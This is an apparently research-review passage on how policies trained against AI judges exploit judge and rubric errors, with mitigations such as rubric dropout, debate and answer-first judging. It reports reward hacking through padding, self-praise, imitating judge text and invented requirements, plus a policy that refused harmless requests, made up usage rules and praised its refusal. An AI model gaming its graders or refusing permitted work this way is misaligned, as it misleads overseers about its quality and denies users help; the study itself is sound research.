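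Most of the false credits came from three kinds of lax reading, illustrated here with invented medical criteria. When a criterion requires advice to stop a drug and call a doctor, a lax judge passes an answer that only mentions the doctor. When it requires the reason older patients need a lower dose, the judge passes an answer that gives the dose but leaves the reader to infer why. When it requires a warning about drowsiness, the judge passes a general remark about side effects. Broad, plausible text on the right topic would earn all three credits. GPT-5.4 diagnosed the errors and a smaller OpenAI model sorted the diagnoses, so these categories are one model family's account of another judge's mistakes.

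### Which errors a policy can learn to use

Results on school arithmetic, checked against an answer key instead of by a panel, also depend on the training judge. In Wang's runs with the smallest policy, Qwen2.5 judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 45%, 27% and 16% of wrong answers at first, and 99%, 86% and 47% late in training. Judge size doesn't fully explain the differences. Late in training, a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters accepted 76% of the same policy's wrong answers, and an OLMo judge with 7 billion accepted 89%.

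On open-ended tasks, the choice of judge can matter as much as whether the model is trained at all. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained one small model under five judges with the same rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect graders and concluded that the harm from a grader's errors depends more on whether the policy can learn to trigger them than on how often they occur. In one experiment they cite, other researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions at random, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% under correct rewards. In another, the grader wrongly passed answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 86% to under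 1%. The policy can't learn to trigger errors that occur at random. GPT-4o-mini's errors in the medical and science runs probably did harm because loosely relevant text triggers them so reliably.

### Judge error and rubric error

In the comparisons that produced the exploitation rate, the panel used the same rubrics as the training judge. If a rubric rewards the wrong things, every judge that applies it faithfully will reward them too. The judges then share the error, so it cancels out of the grader gap no matter how many developers supply the judges.

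Mahmoud and colleagues exposed this kind of fault by having the three panel models compare answers with and without the rubric. The answers, to 500 medical prompts, came from the starting policy and the policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge. The models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting policy's on 78.4% when they didn't.

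The same three models gave both verdicts, so a weak judge can't explain the reversal. The judges were right that the trained policy met more of the criteria, but the criteria covered only part of what makes an answer good. Without a rubric, the judges rated the trained policy's answers on scales from 1 to 7, scoring them 1.1 points higher for completeness, 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness. Their overall rating dropped from 4.9 to 3.9.

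Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight goes to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, and less than 9% goes to criteria that penalize faults. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Over training, the policy's pass rate rose from 28% to 43% on the presence criteria but fell from 52% to 50% on the fault criteria. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

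*Rubric Dropout* prints a rubric from the same collection with odd criteria. It is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Another requires two synonymous names for the injury to appear at least twice each, so even a perfect judge would have to give credit for the repetition.

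The judges without a rubric still had instructions to score conciseness and relevance, and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The rubrics neglect these faults, so the instructions probably widened the reversal. They are less likely to explain the lower marks for factual correctness, because Mahmoud and colleagues separately counted the claims in the answers and found more incorrect ones as training went on.

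A stronger training judge reduced this damage but didn't remove it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.3 points after training under GPT-4o-mini and by about 1 point under GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the losses were 1.7 and 0.3 points. On HealthBench, where over a fifth of the weight penalizes faults, a trained medical policy lost only 0.24 overall in the same analysis. This fits the explanation, although Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational and have not yet trained on rubrics that give faults a different weight. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses the problem by repairing defects in the rubrics before training starts.

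These tasks mostly measure answer quality, but a few results bear on values, and they suggest that a developer who saw only the disclaimer score would wrongly think the policy had become more careful. Criteria that ask for a safety disclaimer, such as advice to see a healthcare provider, improved more than any other category, with the policy meeting 26% of them before training and 60% after. Yet the judges without a rubric rated its answers slightly less safe after training, at 5.6 out of 7 instead of 5.8. Its compliance with prohibitions, such as a rule against fabricating eligibility criteria, also fell from 59% to 53%.

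### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

A panel of frontier models is expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no grader, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and let it write an answer. Then they compute how probable the policy finds that answer with the rubric in view, and how probable it finds the same answer when it sees only the user's prompt. With $x$ for the prompt and $C$ for the criteria, the size of the gap is in essence

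$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x,C)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is also a KL divergence, but between one policy's behavior with the rubric and without it. If an answer has an average log-probability per token of −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is 0.4. If the figures later in training are −0.5 and −0.7, the gap has shrunk to 0.2, and what the policy writes without the rubric is closer to what it writes with it.

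Answers written with the rubric in view make a good target. In medicine, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training. Even the untrained policy scored 0.75 when it could read the criteria, about twice the highest score the policy trained under GPT-4o-mini reached without them.

The measure's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs. The gap shrank and then widened under GPT-4o-mini, but kept shrinking under GPT-OSS-120B. In the medical runs under GPT-4o-mini, the gap was smallest at the same step as the panel's peak for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and 75 steps before it for the 32-billion-parameter policy. Stopping at the smallest gap would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for the checkpoint with the highest training score. That difference is small, and the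 measure is more useful as a warning that the training score is no longer very informative.

The measure shows less than its name implies. A small gap means that the policy is likely to give rubric-style answers even without the rubric. It doesn't show that the policy holds the value behind a criterion, because a policy that adds disclaimers out of habit would also have a small gap. The measure also inherits every fault in the rubric. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept shrinking in one run even though judges without a rubric rated that run's answers worse than the starting policy's.

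### Two judges throughout training

*Rubric Dropout* tracks scores from a proxy judge and a gold judge throughout training, using test prompts and rubrics held out from training. It trains Qwen3-8B on the medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the proxy judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both grade the policy's answers to the hard part of HealthBench or to ResearchQA, a set of questions about research. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is a practical reason to train against the cheaper judge.

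In the medical run, the gold score, assigned by Claude, peaked at 31.2% near step 240, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two widened from 29 points to 44. In the science run, Claude's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and had fallen by about 22 points at step 600. A fixed difference in strictness between the judges could not explain this divergence, but a change in Claude's errors as the policy changed could.

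Late in training, the reward averaged 98% in medicine and 95% in science, even though the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Every science answer also reached the length limit, so some of the 22 points may reflect answers that were cut off. In almost all disagreements between the judges, GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that Claude did not. On the medical answers at step 600, this happened for 41.5% of the criteria, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%.

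The paper is named after its remedy, which leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. A policy that has learned a shortcut for satisfying "well-organized" earns nothing for it whenever that criterion is missing. The judge scores all 16 answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, since otherwise an answer could score higher just because its criteria were easier. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

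Leaving out criteria at random does not change, on average, which answers come out ahead. Let $d_k$ be the points by which an answer beats its group's average on criterion $k$, and let training drop each criterion independently with probability $f$. Every answer's expected lead shrinks by the same factor, $1-f$, which GRPO's scaling then removes. What differs between answers is the variance of the lead,

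$$f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2.$$

Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. With $f = 0.5$, the variance is 4 for the narrow lead and 1 for the broad one. The reward for narrow tricks is therefore noisier, which should make the policy learn them more slowly. The paper offers this as motivation, not as a proven mechanism.

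Dropping about half the criteria reduced the decline. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, Claude's score rose from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The peaks barely changed, and the science policy still lost about 16 points after its peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what matters.

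The science result is more convincing than the medical one because dropout raised the late gold score for all three policy sizes and at both rates tested. The medical gains are about as large as the difference between repeated runs. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, dropping half the criteria gave 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, against 23.2% without dropout. Nearly all the other settings were run only once.

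Rubrics also tend to contain redundant criteria. If three criteria state the same requirement in different words, dropping each with probability one half removes the requirement entirely only one time in eight. The researchers therefore tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which removes the requirement half the time. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from the setting with repeated runs, but in the earlier pair of runs there, dropping blocks scored lower than dropping single criteria (25.1% versus 26.2%).

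*STAR-GRPO* (2026) addresses the same problem by adjusting how much training relies on GPT-4o-mini's rubric score. An independent judge rated the resulting policy higher, but its proxy score fell from 0.564 to 0.549, so selecting by proxy score would have favored the policy that the judge rated lower.

### Planting a bias on purpose

With an ordinary judge, nobody knows in advance which biases the policy will find. In their planted-bias experiments, Wang and colleagues removed that uncertainty by choosing the feature that earned the bonus. They tried four features: certain words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on an instruction-following task and on HealthBench, and six of these eight settings led to exploitation.

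The policy began to exploit some biases much sooner than others. On HealthBench, it began to exploit the warm closing around step 68 and the favored words around step 91, but self-praise only around step 460. On the instruction-following task, it began to exploit the favored words around step 116, the format around step 301 and self-praise around step 478.

Wang and colleagues explain the order by how often each feature accompanied good answers early in training. They compare the odds of finding the feature in successful answers with the odds in unsuccessful ones. The ratio was between 0.9 and 1.1 for the favored words and the warm closing, which were therefore about equally common in good and bad answers. For self-praise it was between 0.5 and 0.6. Training that favored good answers therefore also made self-praise rarer, so the policy had fewer chances to learn that self-praise was rewarded.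 Six runs are limited evidence for a rule, but the order held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. If it also holds for natural biases, policies will first exploit features that often accompany good work, such as length and structure, which observers are least likely to find suspicious.

In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the planted feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after discovery. The exception was the format, probably because it is hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. When the researchers asked for each feature directly, the model produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

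The ordinary judge in these runs was the reference for quality. Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. Outside tests confirmed that exploitation did harm. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

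Arena-Hard, an outside test in which a language model compares answers in pairs, did not reveal the damage from a planted bias. On the instruction-following task, the policy that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors the same habits.

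## When are stronger or unrelated judges fooled as well?

As the Arena-Hard result suggests, a held-out judge reveals an exploited error only if it doesn't make the same error. A judge that is larger or comes from a different developer may still make it.

### Copying the gold judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring make better training graders than judges that score immediately. Like Gao and colleagues, they trained smaller models to imitate a large gold judge. The gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and score, a step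 called distillation, and were then trained further on scoring with reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues trained three small policies, one from the Llama family and two from Qwen, for up to 1,200 steps against one judge at a time. Under the quick judges, most policies eventually reached the training judge's maximum score of 9, while the gold score rose and then collapsed. Larger quick judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak in the gold score, but neither the largest quick judge nor a KL penalty prevented the collapse.

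The gold score also rose under the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. Anyone comparing the two scores would have concluded that the training had worked.

The answers were useless. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all followed the same strategy. The policy refused a harmless request, made up a usage rule to justify the refusal, and then praised the refusal. The steep climb probably began when the policies found such tricks. In terms of the earlier algebra, quality fell but shared error rose by more, so both scores went up and the gap between them stayed small.

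Early runs had produced manipulative answers, so Liu and colleagues had already added instructions against them to the gold judge's prompt. They later rewrote the prompt to target this particular strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, which used a different judge, new prompts, and comparisons between pairs of answers instead of single scores. GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's creative writing to a baseline model's 89.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model, scored 85.2%. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, the Llama policy scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. This policy attributed to the user extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat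 them as genuine.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so this is evidence that such tricks carry over to another model and test format, but not evidence that they carry over to another model family. The two Qwen policies trained with single-score reasoning judges scored lower than the Llama policy on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the starting model.

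Distillation seems to be why the gold judge's score rose too. The table shows how closely several training judges agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers (100 is perfect agreement) and how the gold scores of policies trained against them changed.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Quick, 14B | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| Quick, 14B, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
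| Reasoning, 8B, without distillation | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| Reasoning, 4B, with distillation | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, with distillation | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

Agreement on ordinary answers did not predict the outcome, probably because a judge that learns the gold judge's reasoning also learns its errors, so a policy that exploits those errors fools both judges. When the distilled reasoning averaged 43 tokens instead of 982, the gold score fell in a way more like its fall under the quick judges. With the smallest distilled judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score also rose and then fell, though more mildly than with its quick counterpart.

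A developer repeats this experiment by distilling an inexpensive training judge from a strong model and then checking the policy with the same strong model. The policy is not trained directly on the strong model's scores, but the distilled judge carries the strong model's errors into training.

### Wrong answers that cross families

Tricks that fool one judge can also fool others without distillation. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school arithmetic problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and learn from pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou then asked other judges to grade the wrong answers from before and after training.

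| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |

Every judge was fooled more often after training, including the two from other developers. Acceptance rose by about 25 points under the training judge, but only 15 under Gemma and 9 under Llama. A researcher using the Llama judge would have been right to worry about the widening gap between it and the training judge, but would still have mistaken some of the training judge's errors for progress.

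Zhou held accuracy down on purpose by having the policy answer with little reasoning, and this matters for how large the effect can get. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers it rejects. The pass rate then exceeds the accuracy by

$$(1-a)f - am.$$

With $a = 0.20$, $f = 0.91$ and $m = 0.03$, the excess is 0.72. With $a = 0.85$ and the same judge, it is only 0.11, because there are few wrong answers left to accept. When Zhou let the policies reason at length, their accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the measured excess was 0.09 to 0.13. The danger is therefore greatest when the policy often fails at what the judge is grading.

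Wang also tested whether the errors transferred by giving a small Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, while those that had fooled the two larger ones fooled it some of the time. This pattern is tentative because some of the answers counted as fooling the largest Qwen judge were correct, but the software had misread them. A possible explanation is that a weak judge's errors are mostly specific to that judge, while the wrong answers that still fool a better judge are harder for any judge to spot. Mahmoud and colleagues found similar types of error under their weak and strong training judges.

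### What makes a judge easy to fool

In the main experiment, Wang tries to separate two possible reasons a judge resists exploitation. The judge may be good at telling right from wrong, or it may be far more capable than the policy. Wang paired two policies, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with eight judges in twelve combinations. Some combinations have different judges but similar gaps in capability between judge and policy.

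The judges accepted more answers as training went on in all eleven combinations where Wang logged their acceptance rate. Average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and it fell under the weaker judges. The smaller policy's average accuracy fell from 33% to 9% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge and to 2% with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

Wang repeated the training recipe with the answer key as the reward, to test whether it could teach these policies any arithmetic. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it failed to improve under the judges because of their rewards. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero, and it may not have been able to improve much under any reward in so short a run. But its accuracy did not fall, so the recipe alone doesn't explain the collapse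 to 9% and 2%.

To compare judges that start with different error rates, Wang used a "fooled fraction". If a judge accepts a share $F_0$ of wrong answers before training and $F$ late in training, the fraction is

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}.$$

For example, with the smaller policy, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge rose from 16% to 47%, which is 31 points out of a possible 84, or 0.37.

Wang measured each judge's accuracy before training as the chance that it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across the twelve combinations, more accurate judges tended to have lower fooled fractions, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The fooled fraction was less strongly correlated with the judge's lead over the policy, at −0.30, and that interval included zero.

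In one planned comparison, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion-parameter policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Yet the smaller judge's fooled fraction reached 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner and ended 0.40 higher. If the lead were what mattered, the smaller judge should have resisted being fooled for at least as long.

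Twelve combinations are too few to rule out the capability gap as the cause. The interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate, because each combination rests on only two to four runs and many share a judge or a policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

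Model families still differ widely on this measure. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fooled fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Initial accuracy puts these three in the right order but doesn't fully explain the differences between judges. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was as accurate as the Llama judge with the same policy, but its fooled fraction was 0.82.

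A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can be easier to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that see the reference answer. One fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the model it came from, yet on hard problems policies learned to exploit it in all three runs and the original model in only one. A better predictor of exploitation was the rate at which the policy already produced a particular kind of flawed answer, multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. For example, a flaw that appears once in 100 answers and is accepted 30% of the time is rewarded more than three times as often as one that appears once in 1,000 and is accepted 90% of the time. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws in their policies first, because the flaws were otherwise too rare to be exploited in runs of this length. Their rule concerns which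 flaw a policy exploits first, and flaws that the judge accepted more readily sometimes took over later.

### Giving the judge a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind put more weight on the gap in capability. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they argue that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, as it will be if developers use each generation of models to train the next. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The two models were about equally good at the problems at first, but the policy soon became better. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

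With the judge alone, the policy's score kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. About a third of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained text written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic who reads the solution and argues that it is wrong. The judge reads both and votes eight times. If six votes go to the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, so the critic profits from exposing whatever the solver tries to slip past the judge. Accuracy now peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training with the true answers as the reward reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

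$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the difference.

The 45% figure makes a gain of two percentage points sound bigger than it is. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, since without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training. Some of that stability may have arisen because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch, which gave it less opportunity to find the judge's weak points.

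When Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, policies exploited it sooner. Letting the solver answer the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. These results fit their view that a weaker judge makes matters worse, but they fit Wang's view equally well, because weakening the judge both lowers its accuracy and widens the gap.

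In early runs without a length limit, the critic exploited the judge by writing longer and longer critiques and won on nearly every problem, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. Even then, it used bold type, capitals and exaggerated claims of fatal errors, and with the weakened judge it invented quotations. In a companion post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something is added to prevent it.

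One proposal for tasks without an answer key is to train with smaller models and use a more powerful held-out judge as a stand-in for the truth. Liu and colleagues used such a judge, and it gave top scores to needless refusals. But their training judges were copies of it, so an unrelated judge might have done better.

### What averaging removes

A developer could also train or test with several judges and average their scores. Afrin and Shihab work out when this helps. Suppose an answer deserves a 5. If one judge gives it a 7 and another gives it a 3, the average is right. If both give it a 7, the average is 2 points too high, so agreement between judges doesn't show that their average is right.

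In general, let each of $J$ judges make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. Their covariance, which measures how far the errors move together, is then $\rho\sigma^2$, and the error of the average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

For two judges with $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance is 0.5 if their errors are unrelated, 0.8 if $\rho = 0.6$, and 1 if they always err together. Adding judges shrinks only the first term, so with $\rho = 0.6$ the variance stays above 0.6 no matter how many judges are used.

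Afrin and Shihab extend this to best-of-n sampling, where the answer with the highest average score is chosen from $K$ answers. If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution and $v$ is the variance above, the chosen answer's score overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, leaving fixed biases aside. For 32 answers, that limit is 2.6 with one judge, 1.9 with the unrelated pair and 2.4 with the correlated pair, so a second judge gives little protection if its errors largely repeat the first one's.

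Disagreement between judges is a poor warning sign for the same reason. The expected disagreement within the pair, measured as the average squared distance from their mean, is $(1-\rho)/2$, or 0.2 when $\rho = 0.6$. The variance of their average error is 0.8 at the same $\rho$, and the two quantities sum to 1 for every value of $\rho$. So for judges of a given individual quality, less disagreement means more shared error.

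Afrin and Shihab also tested five real judges, mostly reward models, on 120 arithmetic problems with 32 candidate answers each. Averaging all five judges' scores selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge, and it overstated quality less. No more elaborate way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The test was hard to learn from because only 3% of the candidate answers were correct. In a separate test, four judges provided about as much information as one and a half independent judges would.

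### How much judges' errors overlap

That last figure comes from a simple conversion. A panel of $J$ judges whose errors have average correlation $\rho$ is worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges of the same quality. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that shortfall across the datasets Kohli tried.

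*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three more recent judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each chose which of two answers was better on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, and on a set of safety preferences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench and 0.60 on the safety set, so the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. The safety figure is closest to the grading of values.

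These correlations may overstate how often the judges share real mistakes. Afrin and Shihab prove that random noise in the reference standard cannot be distinguished from an error shared by every judge, since judges who answer correctly all appear wrong when the label is wrong. The three judges were right on about 92% of the RewardBench pairs. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges otherwise erred independently, the measured correlation would still be about 0.43. On the safety set, where the judges disagreed with the labels 29% of the time, about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to produce a correlation of 0.60. That rate is high, but human raters often disagree at about the same rate. Kohli's result is harder to explain by label noise, because 100 people had labeled every item.

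The evidence on whether using a judge from a different developer helps is mixed. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labeling products for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. A panel of 21 judge configurations there was worth about 2.6 independent judges. Yue and Vance's result for judges from four labs also suggests that changing developer is not enough.

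Whether two models make the same mistakes may depend more on how capable they are than on which company made them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

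Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges made many more mistakes and were right only about two thirds of the time on RewardBench. The mixed panel's majority vote was also slightly less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three strongest judges (93.3%).

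All of these correlations come from ordinary answers, but training against a panel pushes a policy toward answers that every member accepts. Zhou tested the strictest voting rule, under which an answer passed only if a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all accepted it. The panel still passed 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Independent judges with the same error rates would have passed about 47%, so most of the failure came from the leniency of the individual judges and less from errors they shared. When Zhou used this panel as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%, though that judge belongs to the same family as the policy and one of the panel members.

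Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing did work. When Qwen3-4B was only told to recompute the solution and reject when in doubt, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, with the policy's answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%. A Llama judge improved almost as much. A judge that commits to its own answer independently can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here.

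The method needs a judge that can solve the task, and in a similar test on programming, it made the weakest judge slightly worse. It also needs answers short enough to compare exactly, and few questions about honesty or fairness have such answers. A truthfulness judge could still use part of the method, for example by looking up whether a cited trial exists before reading the policy's claims about it.

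## Do AI judges favor their own model family?

A held-out grader that shares its origin with the training grader misses some of the overfitting, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with reward models. A judge related to the policy is also a problem if it favors its own family's writing, because a held-out Qwen judge might then give a Qwen policy credit for sounding like Qwen.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared AI judges' verdicts with human ones and found signs that some judges overrated their own answers, a tendency called self-preference bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examined whether judges favor their own texts because they recognize them. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles, then chose the better summary in each pair and, separately, identified which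 was their own. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reached over 90% after fine-tuning on 500 examples, and the better a fine-tuned model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues note that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Researchers have separated the two explanations by controlling for human ratings of quality, by using tasks with an answer key, and by having different judges rank the same answer.

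### Controlling for human ratings

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and then score all 5,364 answers, their own included. Three trained human raters scored each answer on the same scales, such as helpfulness, completeness and factual correctness. Leaving out a term for differences between the scales, the regression for judge $j$ is

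$$\text{score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}],$$

where $S$ is the average human rating and each bracket is 1 if its label is true and 0 otherwise. The terms $\delta_j$ and $\beta_j$ capture how strict the judge is and how closely it follows the human ratings. Whatever extra credit it gives its own answers goes into $\gamma_j$, and extra credit for the rest of its family goes into $\lambda$. For example, with $\beta_j = 0.8$, $\gamma_j = 0.25$ and no other terms, the judge scores an answer that people rate 0.5 at 0.4 if another developer's model wrote it and at 0.65 if it wrote the answer itself.

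GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly when scoring faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but nearly all the average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and the self-preference was about as large as the 0.02 difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

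If human raters miss merits in a strong model's answers, the regression counts the judge's credit for those merits as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with ratings from AI judges whose model families they had left out of the comparison, and found a similar pattern. Controlling for answer length also made little difference.

### Bias or uncertainty?

Raters aren't needed when questions have an answer key. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions. They looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. On the mathematics questions, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, it was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86%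 of the time. Stronger models were wrong less often, but they tended to favor their own answers more when they were wrong.

The 86% looks like strong evidence of bias, but a model that has got a problem wrong is also badly placed to judge it. It might have preferred the same mistake from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer to the same question from another model. The bias is then

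$$P(\text{judge favors its own inferior answer}) - P(\text{judge favors another model's inferior answer}),$$

with the same better answer as the opponent in both cases. Applied to four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. About half of the results lost statistical significance.

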